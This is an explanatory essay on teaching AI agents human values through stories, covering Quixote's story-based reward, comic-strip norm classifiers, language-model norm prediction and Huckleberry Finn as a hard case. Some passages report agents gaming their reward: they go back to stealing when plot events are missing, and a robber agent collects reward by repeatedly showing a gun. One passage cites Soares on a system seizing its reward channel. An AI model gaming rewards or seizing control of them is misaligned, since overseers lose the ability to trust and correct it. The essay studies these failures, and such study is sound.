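# Can cultural values be learned from human-written stories without their biases and contradictions?

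## What it would mean to learn values from stories

Researchers say an AI system has *value alignment* when it pursues only goals that benefit people. In February 2016, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, suggested using stories to achieve this. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), they hypothesized that a machine able to read and understand stories could learn the values that the storytellers' culture tacitly holds. They also presented an early system, Quixote, which learned from very simple stories about errands.

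They turned to stories because there are too many values to write down. Georgia Tech (2016), in a news release under the same title, illustrated the problem with a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. The robot could rob the pharmacy and run, deal politely with the pharmacist, or wait in line. If only speed counts, it robs the pharmacy. A programmer can forbid robbery, but then the robot may push to the front of the queue, and forbidding that too still leaves any misbehavior the programmer did not think of.

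*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why adding prohibitions one at a time is a poor strategy. Suppose someone builds a very capable system to bring about as many signs of human happiness as possible. Its best plan is to manufacture huge numbers of cheap dolls that mimic happiness. If the builder then requires real humans, drugging people becomes an effective plan, and if the builder forbids drugs, the system can still use the next closest method, such as directly manipulating the brain's pleasure centres. Each ban leaves the goal unchanged. The problem is what the goal omits, and nobody can be sure of having listed every omission. Soares compares this with recognising a cat in a video, where writing the rule by hand is close to hopeless but a system can learn from examples. Perhaps a system can learn values in a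 similar way.

Children don't get a complete list of rules either. They learn a good deal from parents and school, and some of it from stories. Riedl said in a radio interview, Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), that robots don't have a lifetime in which to grow up, and stories were meant to make up for that. A robot could instead copy human demonstrations, but Harrison objected in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that this would take a great many of them, whereas stories are plentiful. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, including Riedl and Harrison, add in a follow-up, *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), that people find it hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. A story can do this easily, for example by having a character steal medicine and come to regret it.

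Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, calls the larger aim *machine enculturation*, which means instilling a society's norms, customs, values and etiquette in computers so that they relate to people more readily and avoid harming them or disrupting social life. Computers would learn these from the collected fiction of different cultures, from the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree to popular entertainment. Riedl argues that fiction is usable for this because writers tend to give their protagonists the conduct they admire. Protagonists are therefore "enacting the values of the culture to which they belong", whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world. Antagonists break the rules and usually suffer for it.

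Many protagonists are antiheroes, but Riedl told Science Friday that a learning system picks out what recurs most often, and antiheroes are a small minority of everything a society has produced. The system should therefore learn the values that a culture cherishes, provided that nobody tampers with the selection of stories. In Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, Riedl was "very uncomfortable with curation" because whoever leaves stories out is claiming to know better than the whole society what is right.

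### How a machine reads stories

In 2016, neither Quixote nor any other system could read novels. The stories Quixote used were closer to instructions, with sentences such as "John stands in line waiting for the teller". Language models have since overcome much of this limitation, and readers need a few terms from language model training to follow what has become of the proposal.

A *corpus* is the collection of texts from which a system learns. Riedl's long-term vision is a corpus that would contain all of a society's popular fiction, but Quixote's corpus was a set of short narratives that people wrote on request.

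A *language model* is a system trained to predict the missing or next words in a passage. A model that does this well enough can also converse and carry out tasks. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, on a very large corpus that includes novels and fairy tales as well as news reports, manuals and forum posts. *Fine-tuning* is later training on a smaller corpus chosen for a particular purpose.

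Frazier and colleagues provide an example of the second stage. They used *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. They collected 1,387 sentences from strips published from 1995 to 2017, replaced the two names with pronouns, and fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on half of them. BERT correctly classified 61.4% of the remaining sentences as proper or improper conduct before fine-tuning and 90.8% after. Twenty people scored 81.8% on the same task, though the comparison slightly favours the model, because it had been trained on the strip's own labels and the people had only their own judgement.

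A *reward* is a number that an agent learns to make as large as possible. The agent tries different actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to more reward. At the pharmacy, a reward for speed alone favours theft. Quixote, described in *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), builds its reward from the stories instead, so the agent gets more reward for acting as the characters do.

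### Values and norms in a pharmacy queue

"Values" in this debate covers several things that a story can convey separately, and the pharmacy is a convenient place to pull them apart.

A *value* is something a person or group holds to be worth pursuing or protecting. One value behind the queue at the pharmacy counter is fairness, the idea that nobody's time counts for more than anybody else's. A *descriptive norm* is what most people in a group do, and at this pharmacy most customers join the end of the line. An *injunctive norm* is what people in the group think one ought to do and will blame others for not doing. The muttering when a man walks past the line to the counter is evidence of an injunctive norm.

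Descriptive and injunctive norms are easy to confuse because they mostly coincide, but they can differ. Most customers in a pharmacy may pay by card without anyone thinking it wrong to pay in cash. Half of them may jump the queue when the pharmacist turns round, even though all of them, including those who do it, agree that it is wrong. A learner that only counts what characters do will learn the descriptive norm. To learn the injunctive norm, it also has to pick up signs of disapproval, such as muttering from other customers.

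Experiments can easily shift from asking what is proper to asking what people do. In the *Goofus & Gallant* strips, the labels record whether conduct is proper. To test their models on other material, Frazier and colleagues had crowdworkers label sentences from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots, and asked them to consider whether the behaviour would be *surprising* in its context, which is closer to asking what people do. Riedl's slides in the *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) draw a related distinction between value alignment, which keeps an agent from acting against human values ("often Western values"), and *normative alignment*, which biases it toward what a society expects.

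A *stereotype* is a fixed association between a social group and a trait or role. For example, the pharmacist in many stories might always be a man and the assistant who fetches the boxes a woman, or the person who jumps the queue might always be a foreigner. Even if no author states these associations as lessons, a system that learns from recurring patterns will encounter them just as it encounters the practice of queuing. Stereotypes are one kind of *bias*, a slant in how stories portray people or events, but the word has three senses that are worth distinguishing.

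A *contradiction* is two or more moral verdicts that cannot all be followed in the same case. For example, one story praises a customer who waits her turn however rushed she is, while another praises a father who shoves past everyone because his child cannot breathe. Both may be good stories, but an agent sent to fetch an inhaler cannot follow both.

### The four premises

Riedl and Harrison state their idea as one hypothesis, but building anything on it depends on four premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

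1. *Stories reflect the values of the culture that produced them.* This is false if the stories systematically favour values that most members of the culture do not hold.
2. *A learner can recover those values from the text.* This is false if the text leaves out what the learner would need, or if the learner settles on some other pattern that fits the text equally well.
3. *What the learner recovers is what people want it to act on.* This is false if the values it recovers include some that people would not want a machine to follow, such as a storyteller's contempt for foreigners.
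4. *The result is coherent enough to guide action.* This is false if the recovered values give opposing verdicts in the same case and nothing in them settles which should prevail.

Premise 1 has a weak and a strong reading. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) reports the claim that stories are *necessarily* reflections of their culture and society. The weak reading, that stories reflect their culture in some way, is hard to deny, since even a satire about queue-jumpers could only come from people who queue. But an agent needs the strong reading, that protagonists behave in ways the culture at large approves of, and this is not necessarily true. Riedl's own phrasing is inconsistent on this point. Riedlispoke to WABE of stories encoding "the values of the writers", and writers are hardly a random sample of their society.

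On premise 2, Riedl observes that people leave out of their stories what they expect others to know already. A news report of a bank robbery gives only what sets that robbery apart, so all stories worth telling are in some sense outliers. This weakens the hope that a culture's values will emerge through repetition alone. Hardly anyone writes about a customer who queued, paid and went home unless a researcher asks them to, which is how Quixote got its corpus.

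Text nonetheless carries more information about everyday norms than one might have guessed. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various acts are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, estimated the average rating for each of the 555 scenarios, and its estimates were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. Three later models beat at least 96% of the participants. The researchers point out that the tasks differed, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models estimated the consensus. The models also made some odd mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 for reading in church, on a scale from 0 to 9, while the Americans' average was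 6.4.

Language models do much worse across cultures, which matters because the hypothesis is meant to apply to any culture. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with survey ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act, with an average correlation with the survey of between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. None of them reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even in Arabic. The study could not determine whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. Because language models learn from text of every kind, neither study isolates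 what stories contribute. Together, the two studies make premise 2 plausible for the United States but doubtful as a claim about cultures in general.

Premise 3 raises the question of who decides. Riedl aimed only for a machine about as good as people are, and told Vice that more stories would make it easier to find the "average behavior". But the average of a society's stories contains things that hardly anyone now wants in a machine. When Riedl and Harrison's groups used *Plotto*, they found some of its plots overtly racist or misogynistic, and removed these while cutting the plot points from 1,462 to 900. They used only recent *Goofus & Gallant* strips because social conventions had changed since the strip began. This curation was sensible, but the standard behind it did not come from the corpus.

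On premise 4, the Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?* noted that heroes sometimes do right by breaking the rules. Robin Hood, for example, is a thief. Counting stories helps less here than Riedl's statistical answer suggests. If nine stories praise waiting and one praises the father with the choking child, the count favours waiting even in the father's case, unless the system has learned why his case is different.

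### Knowing a value and holding it

Even if all four premises were true, the robot might still rob the pharmacy. The premises concern what the machine learns and whether people would want it to act on what it learns, but they do not ensure that it will.

A system *knows* that a culture holds a value if it can tell what people there would approve of and what they would condemn. It *holds* the value itself if the value guides its own choices, even when another consideration, such as speed, favors a different choice. This definition concerns only conduct and leaves open whether the system has subjective experience. An anthropologist may know all of a people's rules of hospitality without following any of them. Soares points out that people understand that sex evolved to be pleasurable because it leads to offspring, yet they use contraceptives without qualms. Similarly, a machine that can work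 out what its makers intended is "not compelled to act accordingly".

Strimling and colleagues' models therefore succeeded at knowing norms. The researchers distinguish between extracting a collective signal from text and "genuine, human-like social understanding", and whether a model would *wait* in a queue is a separate question. There is some evidence that models can know a norm without following it. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested versions of three models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on behaviour documented for different countries, and found that they often recognised the right behaviour in a multiple-choice question but didn't produce it when they wrote freely. With no norm stated in the prompt, the gap between English-speaking countries and the rest was 22 to 26 points in free writing and at most 11 points in multiple choice. The drop thus already appears in written answers, which are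 still some way from actions such as running an errand.

Something has to turn the knowledge into a motive, and in the 2016 proposal the reward does this. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models the corresponding step in a child. While a caregiver is present, the caregiver's approval serves as the reward, and the learner trains an internal model of that approval. Once the caregiver has gone, the internal model supplies the reward. In the paper's simulations, this kept agents from unlearning what they had been taught. A reward built from stories is meant to play a similar role once the stories are no longer present. Soares doubts that this would be enough for a very intelligent system, because it would behave as intended only until it gained control of the channel that delivers the reward.

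Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior without any reward of this kind, and the change may not be what the storyteller intended. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that AI assistants picked up traits, including bad ones, from the human characters they resembled.

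## Learning what people do and learning what is right

Quixote is far simpler than a language model, in which the effects of stories are spread across billions of parameters. One can trace a story through Quixote from the sentence a person typed to the action the agent takes. This makes it a good system for checking whether a learner that copies characters learns what people do or what they think one ought to do.

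### How Quixote turns stories into a reward

Quixote grew out of research on computers that write stories. A program that writes about dinner in a restaurant has to know what happens in restaurants, and entering that knowledge by hand is slow. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, mention a simple model of restaurant behaviour that took 87 rules and a game about a school prom that took more than 5,000. They wanted a less laborious way to obtain *scripts*, which describe the usual order of events in familiar situations. A restaurant script, for example, would have diners order drinks before food.

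Existing text was a poor source of scripts because writers skip the steps their readers already know. So the researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write those steps out. Each worker received a situation and a cast of named characters, and had to describe one activity per sentence, using a single verb and no conditionals. The results are dull ("John stands in line. John orders food.") but easy for a program to process.

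The program then groups sentences from different workers that describe the same event, such as "John orders food" and "Mary orders a burger". It measures how similar the sentences are, puts similar ones into clusters, treats each cluster as one event and discards sentences that don't fit any cluster. Similar sentences can describe different events, such as waiting in line for cinema tickets and then for popcorn, so the program also considers how far into the story each sentence comes.

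The next step is to work out the order of events, which the researchers store in a *plot graph*. *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl) describes Scheherazade, a system that builds plot graphs from workers' stories and uses them for interactive fiction. *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) defines a plot graph as a triple ⟨E, P, M⟩, where E is the set of events. P contains pairs of events in which one must come before the other, though not necessarily immediately before. For example, going to the pharmacy comes before buying a drug. M contains pairs of events that never occur in the same story, such as getting a prescription from the doctor and failing to get one. Some events can be optional.

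Quixote writes out all the plots the graph allows as a *trajectory tree*, in which every path from the root to a leaf is one plot. It records how far the agent has progressed along the tree. Without this record, an agent rewarded for entering a building could keep collecting the reward forever by walking in and out.

The storytellers have never seen the agent's world, so their events still have to be matched to actions that the agent can take. Harrison and Riedl do this with word2vec, a method that turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Quixote adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, does the same for the label of each action, and computes

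$$\mathrm{sim}(E,A)=\frac{1}{n_E}\sum_{e\in E}\cos(e,A)$$

Here E is an event, which is a cluster of n_E sentences. The vector of a sentence in that cluster is e, and the vector of the action's label is A. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. An action matches an event if the average cosine is above a chosen threshold. Events that match no action drop out of the plots.

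An action that carries out the next event of an accepted plot earns a reward, and any other action loses 1 point. In the bank robbery, one of the two test worlds, the basic reward is 2, multiplied by the similarity between the action and the event. In the pharmacy, the other test world, it is 10, multiplied by the share of stories in which the event occurs. An event's value in the pharmacy is therefore directly proportional to how many storytellers mention it, so an event that all of them mention earns twice the reward of one that half of them mention.

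The agent then learns by a standard method, Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of all the reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s, and corrects the estimate after every attempt:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here r is the reward just received, and s′ is the situation that follows. α sets the size of each correction, and γ sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The agent acts mostly at random early in training and later mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

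### Why the agent stops stealing

Pharmacy World is a grid with a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home a strong drug, which requires a prescription, or a weak drug if it can't get the strong one. It can steal whatever it needs, which takes fewer actions than asking and paying.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the reward changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent starts in the pharmacy with cash, and the run ends when it gets home with the drug. In the first row, the agent earns 5 points for arriving home with the drug and loses 1 point for every action. The other rows drop that bonus and reward the agent for following the accepted plot, "buy the drug, go home". It earns 3 points for each action that carries out the next event in the plot and loses 1 point for every other action.

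| Reward (all numbers invented) | Ask, pay, go home | Take the drug, go home | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for arriving with the drug | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | steals |
| Reward from the story | −1 + 3 + 3 = 5 | −1 − 1 = −2 | pays |
| Same, but "buy the drug" is missing from the plot | −1 − 1 + 3 = 1 | −1 + 3 = 2 | steals |
| Same as the second row, but "buy the drug" also matches taking it | −1 + 3 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | steals |

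In the second row, going home after a theft no longer earns anything, because the next event in the plot is still "buy the drug". But taking the drug loses only 1 point, the same as asking the pharmacist for it. The story reward has no specific penalty for theft, which just leads to a smaller total at the end.

Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph by hand, and it produced 213 accepted stories. With the real rewards and 200,000 rounds of practice, the agent behaved as in the second row. It went to the clinic for an examination, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drug and went home. Each examination had a one-in-four chance of failing. If the first failed, the agent went to the bank and then tried the doctor's office. If that failed too, it bought the weak drug instead of stealing the strong one.

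The last two rows correspond to failures that Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl deliberately produced in *Learning from Stories: Using Natural Communication to Train Believable Agents*. They deleted single events from the tree, as would happen if the word matching missed one. Most deletions did no harm, but when they removed "withdraw money" or either of the two "buy" events, the agent went back to stealing. It also stole when "buy strong drugs" matched both purchasing the drug and picking it up, unless the reward for purchasing was large enough to make up for the extra step. One remedy they suggest is to weight each reward by how good the match is. In the invented example, if taking the drug earned only half the reward for "buy", stealing would earn 4.5 points and paying would earn 5, so the agent would go back to paying.

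Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl also showed people pairs of replays and asked which agent acted more like a human. In 108 comparisons with an agent that earned a reward only for bringing a drug home, viewers chose Quixote's agent 74 times and the reward-only agent 20 times, and called the rest equal. In 91 comparisons with an agent modelled on three human players, they chose Quixote's agent 14 times and the human model 42 times. People kept trying for a prescription until they had one, whereas Quixote's agent stopped at the bank between attempts because that was efficient. These are respectable results for a system meant to produce believable characters, but because much humanlike conduct is bad, they don't show that the agent behaved well.

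### Teaching an agent to rob a bank

The same method can teach an agent to commit a crime. In Robbery World, the learning agent chooses actions for a robber called John, a bank teller called Sally and the police. They have 97 possible actions between them, including showing a gun, shooting someone, pressing the alarm and making an arrest. The script came from 60 stories that Mechanical Turk workers had written for an earlier system, described in *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*. In one story, John shows Sally his gun and demands the money. She hands it over and calls the police, and John is eventually convicted of robbery.

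Harrison and Riedl first trained the agent without any stories. When it earned a reward for reaching any ending, the police turned up at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When the reward depended on John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left without dealing with Sally. Neither outcome resembles a robbery as people tell it. With the story reward and events matched to actions by hand, the agent acted out a robbery that agreed with one of the accepted plots.

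When word vectors, rather than people, matched actions to story events, the results depended heavily on the similarity threshold. The cleaned stories had yielded about 350,000 plots, most of them the same events in a slightly different order. A threshold of 0.6 left 2,936 plots, 0.7 left 52, and 0.8 left only 3, because a stricter threshold finds fewer matches and unmatched events drop out. At 0.7 the agent behaved much as it had with the hand-made matches. At 0.8 it still followed an accepted plot, but the robbery no longer included the police because none of their actions was similar enough to the sentences about them. At 0.6 the system made false matches. No action corresponds to "John sees Sally", but the system had to use whatever scored above the threshold, so John collected reward for one event after another by showing Sally his gun. This still counted as a success because the sequence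 of events existed in the corpus.

John at the bank and the customer at the pharmacy each follow a learned script, the order in which events usually unfold during an activity. An injunctive norm concerns whether people ought to do the activity at all, and what others will blame them for along the way. The script and the norm agree at the pharmacy, because the usual way to get a drug is also the approved way. They conflict at the bank, where showing the gun is part of the robbery script even though the people who wrote it into their stories would presumably condemn anyone who did it.

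The arrest is the clearest sign of disapproval in the story of John and Sally, but it doesn't solve this problem. If Quixote finds an action that matches the arrest, it rewards that action for advancing the plot, just as it rewards the threat with the gun. The system cannot represent one event as punishment for another.

Riedl's own account of the method mixes what people do with what is right. Even in very simple stories, he told Science Friday, people usually describe "what should happen, what the computer should expect to happen". The first "should" can mean what is right, but the second can only mean what is likely. Li and colleagues likewise say that scripts record how situations "are expected to unfold", and that they capture social and cultural norms as well as technical knowledge. Scripts do capture norms, since a restaurant script includes paying the bill, but the script doesn't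 distinguish the obligation to pay from the habit of ordering drinks first.

Riedl was careful about this in a comment reproduced in a LessWrong post on *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*. He said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after reading and emulating its stories. The deletion experiments show why the distinction matters. Quixote's agent started stealing when an instruction left out the trip to the bank, because its honesty was a by-product of the points for buying. Someone who believes that stealing is wrong wouldn't start stealing because of that omission.

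Robbery World isn't a failure, because Harrison and Riedl presented it as a way for people who can't program to create video game characters, and a game designer may well want a convincing robber. An errand robot whose errands all come with good scripts also seems to need no concept of theft, so long as it reliably pays. But then whoever decides which tasks to collect stories about is making the moral judgement. The researchers asked for stories about a lawful errand in one case and a robbery in the other, and Quixote treated them alike.

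### Learning approval from a comic strip

To learn an injunctive norm from stories, a system needs some sign of which conduct the storyteller approves of. Most stories don't give one that a program can easily use. Frazier and colleagues got around this by using *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in which the character's name shows whether the conduct is approved. This is closer to teaching right and wrong than anything in Quixote, though it relies on that strip alone.

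Several kinds of program learned the distinction from the 1,387 sentences. A simple neural network classified 68.7% of the unseen sentences correctly, and one designed to tell positive reviews from negative ones reached 75.4%. XLNet, a language model of the same generation as BERT, reached 84.6% after fine-tuning, below BERT's 90.8%. BERT and XLNet are long out of date, and the study is now of historical interest, but its testing method still deserves a close look.

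BERT was trained on the strip's own labels, but that may not be the only reason it beat the human participants, who scored 81.8%. The researchers asked these twenty people whether conduct was surprising, following the protocol they used to label their other test texts. When the participants labelled a sentence as proper conduct, they were right 92.5% of the time, but they missed almost a quarter of Gallant's sentences, perhaps because some of his good deeds are surprising in a child.

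To see whether their classifier worked on more than one comic strip, Frazier and colleagues also tested it on *Plotto*, a handbook of plots, and on summaries of science fiction series and films from fan websites. For the summaries, labellers had to judge conduct by the standards of the fictional universe. The table compares the results with the scores a program would get by always giving the more common label. These baselines are not in the paper but can be calculated from its accuracy, precision and recall figures.

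| Test sentences | Commoner label every time | BERT, trained on the comic only | XLNet, trained on the comic only | BERT, after training on the new texts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 74.5% | 74.1% | 54.3% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | 62.8% | 65.0% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

BERT's 74.1% accuracy on *Plotto* is no better than a program would get by labelling every sentence non-normative. "Normative" is the researchers' term for conduct that conforms to social norms. The published figures fit a test set of 278 sentences, 71 of them labelled normative. Labelling all 278 non-normative would give 207 correct answers, and BERT gave 206.

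BERT had still learned something transferable. Accuracy is a poor measure when one label is much more common than the other. The Matthews correlation is fairer because it takes both kinds of error into account. It is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for answers unrelated to the truth, including the same answer every time. BERT's correlation on *Plotto* was 0.338, compared with 0.103 before training on the comic. It labelled 77 sentences as normative, and 38 of them were, whereas 77 sentences picked at random would have included about 20 normative ones. One of the simpler networks, after extra training on *Plotto*, had slightly higher accuracy than BERT, at 74.8%, but a correlation of only 0.103.

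So BERT learned something about conduct in general from the comic, but not enough to be reliable. The science fiction results support this, with correlations of 0.381 for BERT and 0.427 for XLNet. Further training on labelled sentences from the new texts helped BERT nearly as much as the comic had, raising its correlation to 0.544 on *Plotto* and 0.747 on science fiction. The results before this further training may have been weaker partly because the question changed from what is proper to what is surprising. For example, a villain's forgery in a crime plot is improper but not surprising.

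The choices the researchers made about the data before testing also affect what the scores mean. They used only recent strips, cut *Plotto* from 1,462 events to 900 by removing the racist and misogynistic ones, and selected 800 events by hand from 4,592 science fiction sentences, splitting sentences that mixed good and bad conduct.

Then they dropped the disputed cases. Five people labelled each item, and a *Plotto* event stayed in only if at most one of them disagreed, while a science fiction event stayed in only if none did. This left 555 of the 900 *Plotto* events and 445 of the 800 science fiction events. The filtering had a good practical reason, because one can't mark a classifier right or wrong where people don't agree on the answer. But it removed about two-fifths of the material, and the harder part, since disagreement may reflect a real conflict of values as well as careless labelling.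 The scores therefore measure how well the models classify fairly clear cases, after people had already decided which cases were clear and which old attitudes to leave out.

### Agents guided by a classifier

A classifier only labels sentences. To influence conduct, its labels have to affect an agent's decisions, and two follow-up projects co-authored by Riedl attempted this. The first, *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020), had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue stories, and adjusted it whenever a classifier judged a continuation to be non-normative. According to human judges, the share of non-normative continuations fell from 73% to 53% for *Plotto*, from 27% to 18% for science fiction, and from 58% to 23% for short stories about everyday life. The classifier trained on the comic had not worked well on the everyday stories, which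 is a little surprising because the comic is also about everyday life, and the researchers had to collect new labels for them.

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) then built three small text-based worlds and trained agents with both a task reward and the output of the comic-trained classifier. In one world, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the quickest way is to beat an informant and shoot the robbers. An agent trained with only the task reward learned to favour this route. Two of the agents with the classifier almost always took a longer route, asking the informant politely and persuading the robbers to surrender.

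The post office was harder. There a clerk earns points for stamping forms and misses some by stopping to help a customer. The two agents that had done best as superheroes hardly ever helped. One likely reason is that they multiply the task reward by the classifier's output, and helping a customer earns no task reward. A third agent, which used the classifier to re-rank its possible actions at every step, helped far more often but reached only about 40% of the best task score. It could not weigh helping against stamping, because neither the comic nor the classifier includes information about how much stamping a good deed is worth.

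The measurements also need careful interpretation. In a third world, set in a team's changing room before a match, two of the agents spent about 40% of their actions on conduct that the study counts as normative. But its stated definition covers every action that is off the shortest route and doesn't make the task fail, which, taken literally, would include interrupting teammates.

The classifier itself was erratic. Workers had written several descriptions of each action, and with one set of descriptions the superhero agent went back to mixing decent and violent conduct. On average across the descriptions, the classifier rated "annoy teammates" above "go south" and "make fun of others" above "share ideas". Al Nahian and colleagues add that anyone could produce the opposite kind of agent by reversing the sign of the classifier's output. Both agents would have the same knowledge of what the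 comic approves of.

In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) replaced the comic with a much larger source, 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. They used a model trained on these examples to steer an agent called GALAD through 25 text adventure games. Relative to its progress in the games, GALAD did 25% less harm than the next best agent, but it earned only about 4% of the available score, or slightly less. People who reviewed a sample of situations from the games agreed with the benchmark's labels of good and bad only 67% of the time.

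One comparison in that study illustrates the earlier distinction between a script and a norm. The researchers took an older agent that already had a moral filter and let it learn possible actions from additional transcripts of programs playing such games perfectly. The agent got slightly further in the games, but its average harm score rose from 1.48 to 2.16.

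## What a story shows and what it approves

Few stories mark right and wrong conduct as clearly as *Goofus & Gallant*. Readers usually have to infer what a story approves of, and a learner could mistake several things in the text for signs of approval.

Suppose a man in a story pockets a wallet he finds in the street. He may be proud or ashamed of taking it, and people in his society may think it acceptable to keep lost wallets. His act, his feelings about it and his society's view are all *depiction*, which is what a story shows, whether or not the story conveys approval of it. The story as a whole also conveys some approval or disapproval of the act, its *endorsement*, which may match the man's view, his society's view or that of nobody in the story.

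In the pharmacy stories written for Quixote, the customer pays, thinks she ought to, lives in a town where people pay, and has an author who approves. A learner could pick up any one of these and behave the same way. Finding out which one it picked up takes a story in which they differ, such as Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), which philosophers have been arguing about for fifty years.

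### Huck on the raft

Huck, a white boy of thirteen or fourteen from the slave state of Missouri, is running away from his violent father. He travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. As they approach free territory, Jim talks about buying his wife and children out of slavery, or getting an abolitionist to steal the children if their owner won't sell. Huck is appalled and sets off in a canoe to report him. Two armed men looking for runaways then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and answers that the man is white. Afterwards he feels wretched because he is sure he has done wrong.

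*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) describes this as a conflict between sympathy, meaning any kind of fellow-feeling, and a bad morality, meaning one whose principles Bennett deeply disapproves of. Bennett points out that all the *reasons* in the scene are on the side of turning Jim in. Miss Watson has never harmed Huck, and the children belong to a man he doesn't know. On Jim's side there are only feelings. Jim calls Huck his only friend, and Huck feels sick. It never occurs to Huck that Jim can't be stolen because nobody can own him. Huck concludes that he is too weak to be good, and decides that from now on he will do whatever is handiest.

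So the novel endorses Huck's conduct, while Huck and his society think it wrong. The novel never states this endorsement. Holton's *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* observes that the whole novel is in Huck's voice, so no narrator corrects him. A program that collected the explicit moral judgements in this chapter would learn that helping a slave to escape is a kind of theft.

Twain gave his view outside the book. Introducing the chapter for a reading tour in 1895, he wrote that "a sound heart & a deformed conscience" collide in it and that conscience loses. In the novel, he only threatens to banish anyone who looks for a moral, in a notice at the front. Readers find one anyway, partly because many pages are about the friendship between Huck and Jim, and partly because they already believe slavery is wrong.

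Even Huck's own view is less clear than it looks. In the version Twain read aloud on the tour, Huck adds, "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong." Holton takes this to mean that Huck is confused when he meets the slave hunters, and is not acting against a settled belief. On this reading, Huck's conscience is only one of the moral voices in his head, and it would have tormented him just as much if he had given Jim up.

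### What imitating Huck would teach

An agent that imitates the protagonist, as Quixote does, would act fairly well in this chapter, since it would lie to the slave hunters. But what it would do next depends on why it thinks Huck lied, and the text allows several explanations. Bennett thinks Huck acts on mere feeling. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, thinks that Huck has gotten the impression, from days of talking with Jim, that Jim is a person just like himself. If that is what makes Huck reluctant to turn Jim in, he is acting for a good moral reason without knowing that it is one. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience*, suggests that Huck has only come to feel that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than slaves usually get.

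Clarke points out that his explanation and Arpaly's fit the raft scene equally well. But they would lead to different behaviour towards the next runaway Huck meets. This illustrates the problem with premise 2, that a learner can recover a culture's values from the text. Huck's single lie for Jim is consistent with wanting to protect people in general, his friends, or only Jim.

Clarke's main evidence comes from the last eleven chapters, which literary scholars call "the evasion". The Phelps family is holding Jim in a cabin on its plantation. Huck could easily get him out, but his friend Tom Sawyer wants an escape like the ones in adventure novels, and Huck goes along with it. Tom already knows that Miss Watson freed Jim in her will. For three weeks the boys keep Jim in the cabin and fill it with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, and he badly damages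 his teeth biting on it. Huck raises practical objections to some of Tom's plans but doesn't object to the cruelty.

The table sets out what a learner would take from each episode, depending on what it adopts.

| What the learner adopts | On the raft | On the plantation |
|---|---|---|
| Huck's conduct | Lie to protect Jim | Help to torment Jim |
| Huck's opinion | Protecting Jim is wrong | The trick with the candlestick went very well |
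| The view of Huck's society | Jim is Miss Watson's property | Keep a runaway in chains until his owner turns up |
| The novel's endorsement | Protecting Jim is right | Critics disagree |

Riedl argued that fiction is worth learning from because writers give their protagonists the conduct they admire. Twain admires Huck's conduct on the raft but, on most readings, not his conduct on the plantation. The rule "imitate the protagonist" doesn't distinguish between the two.

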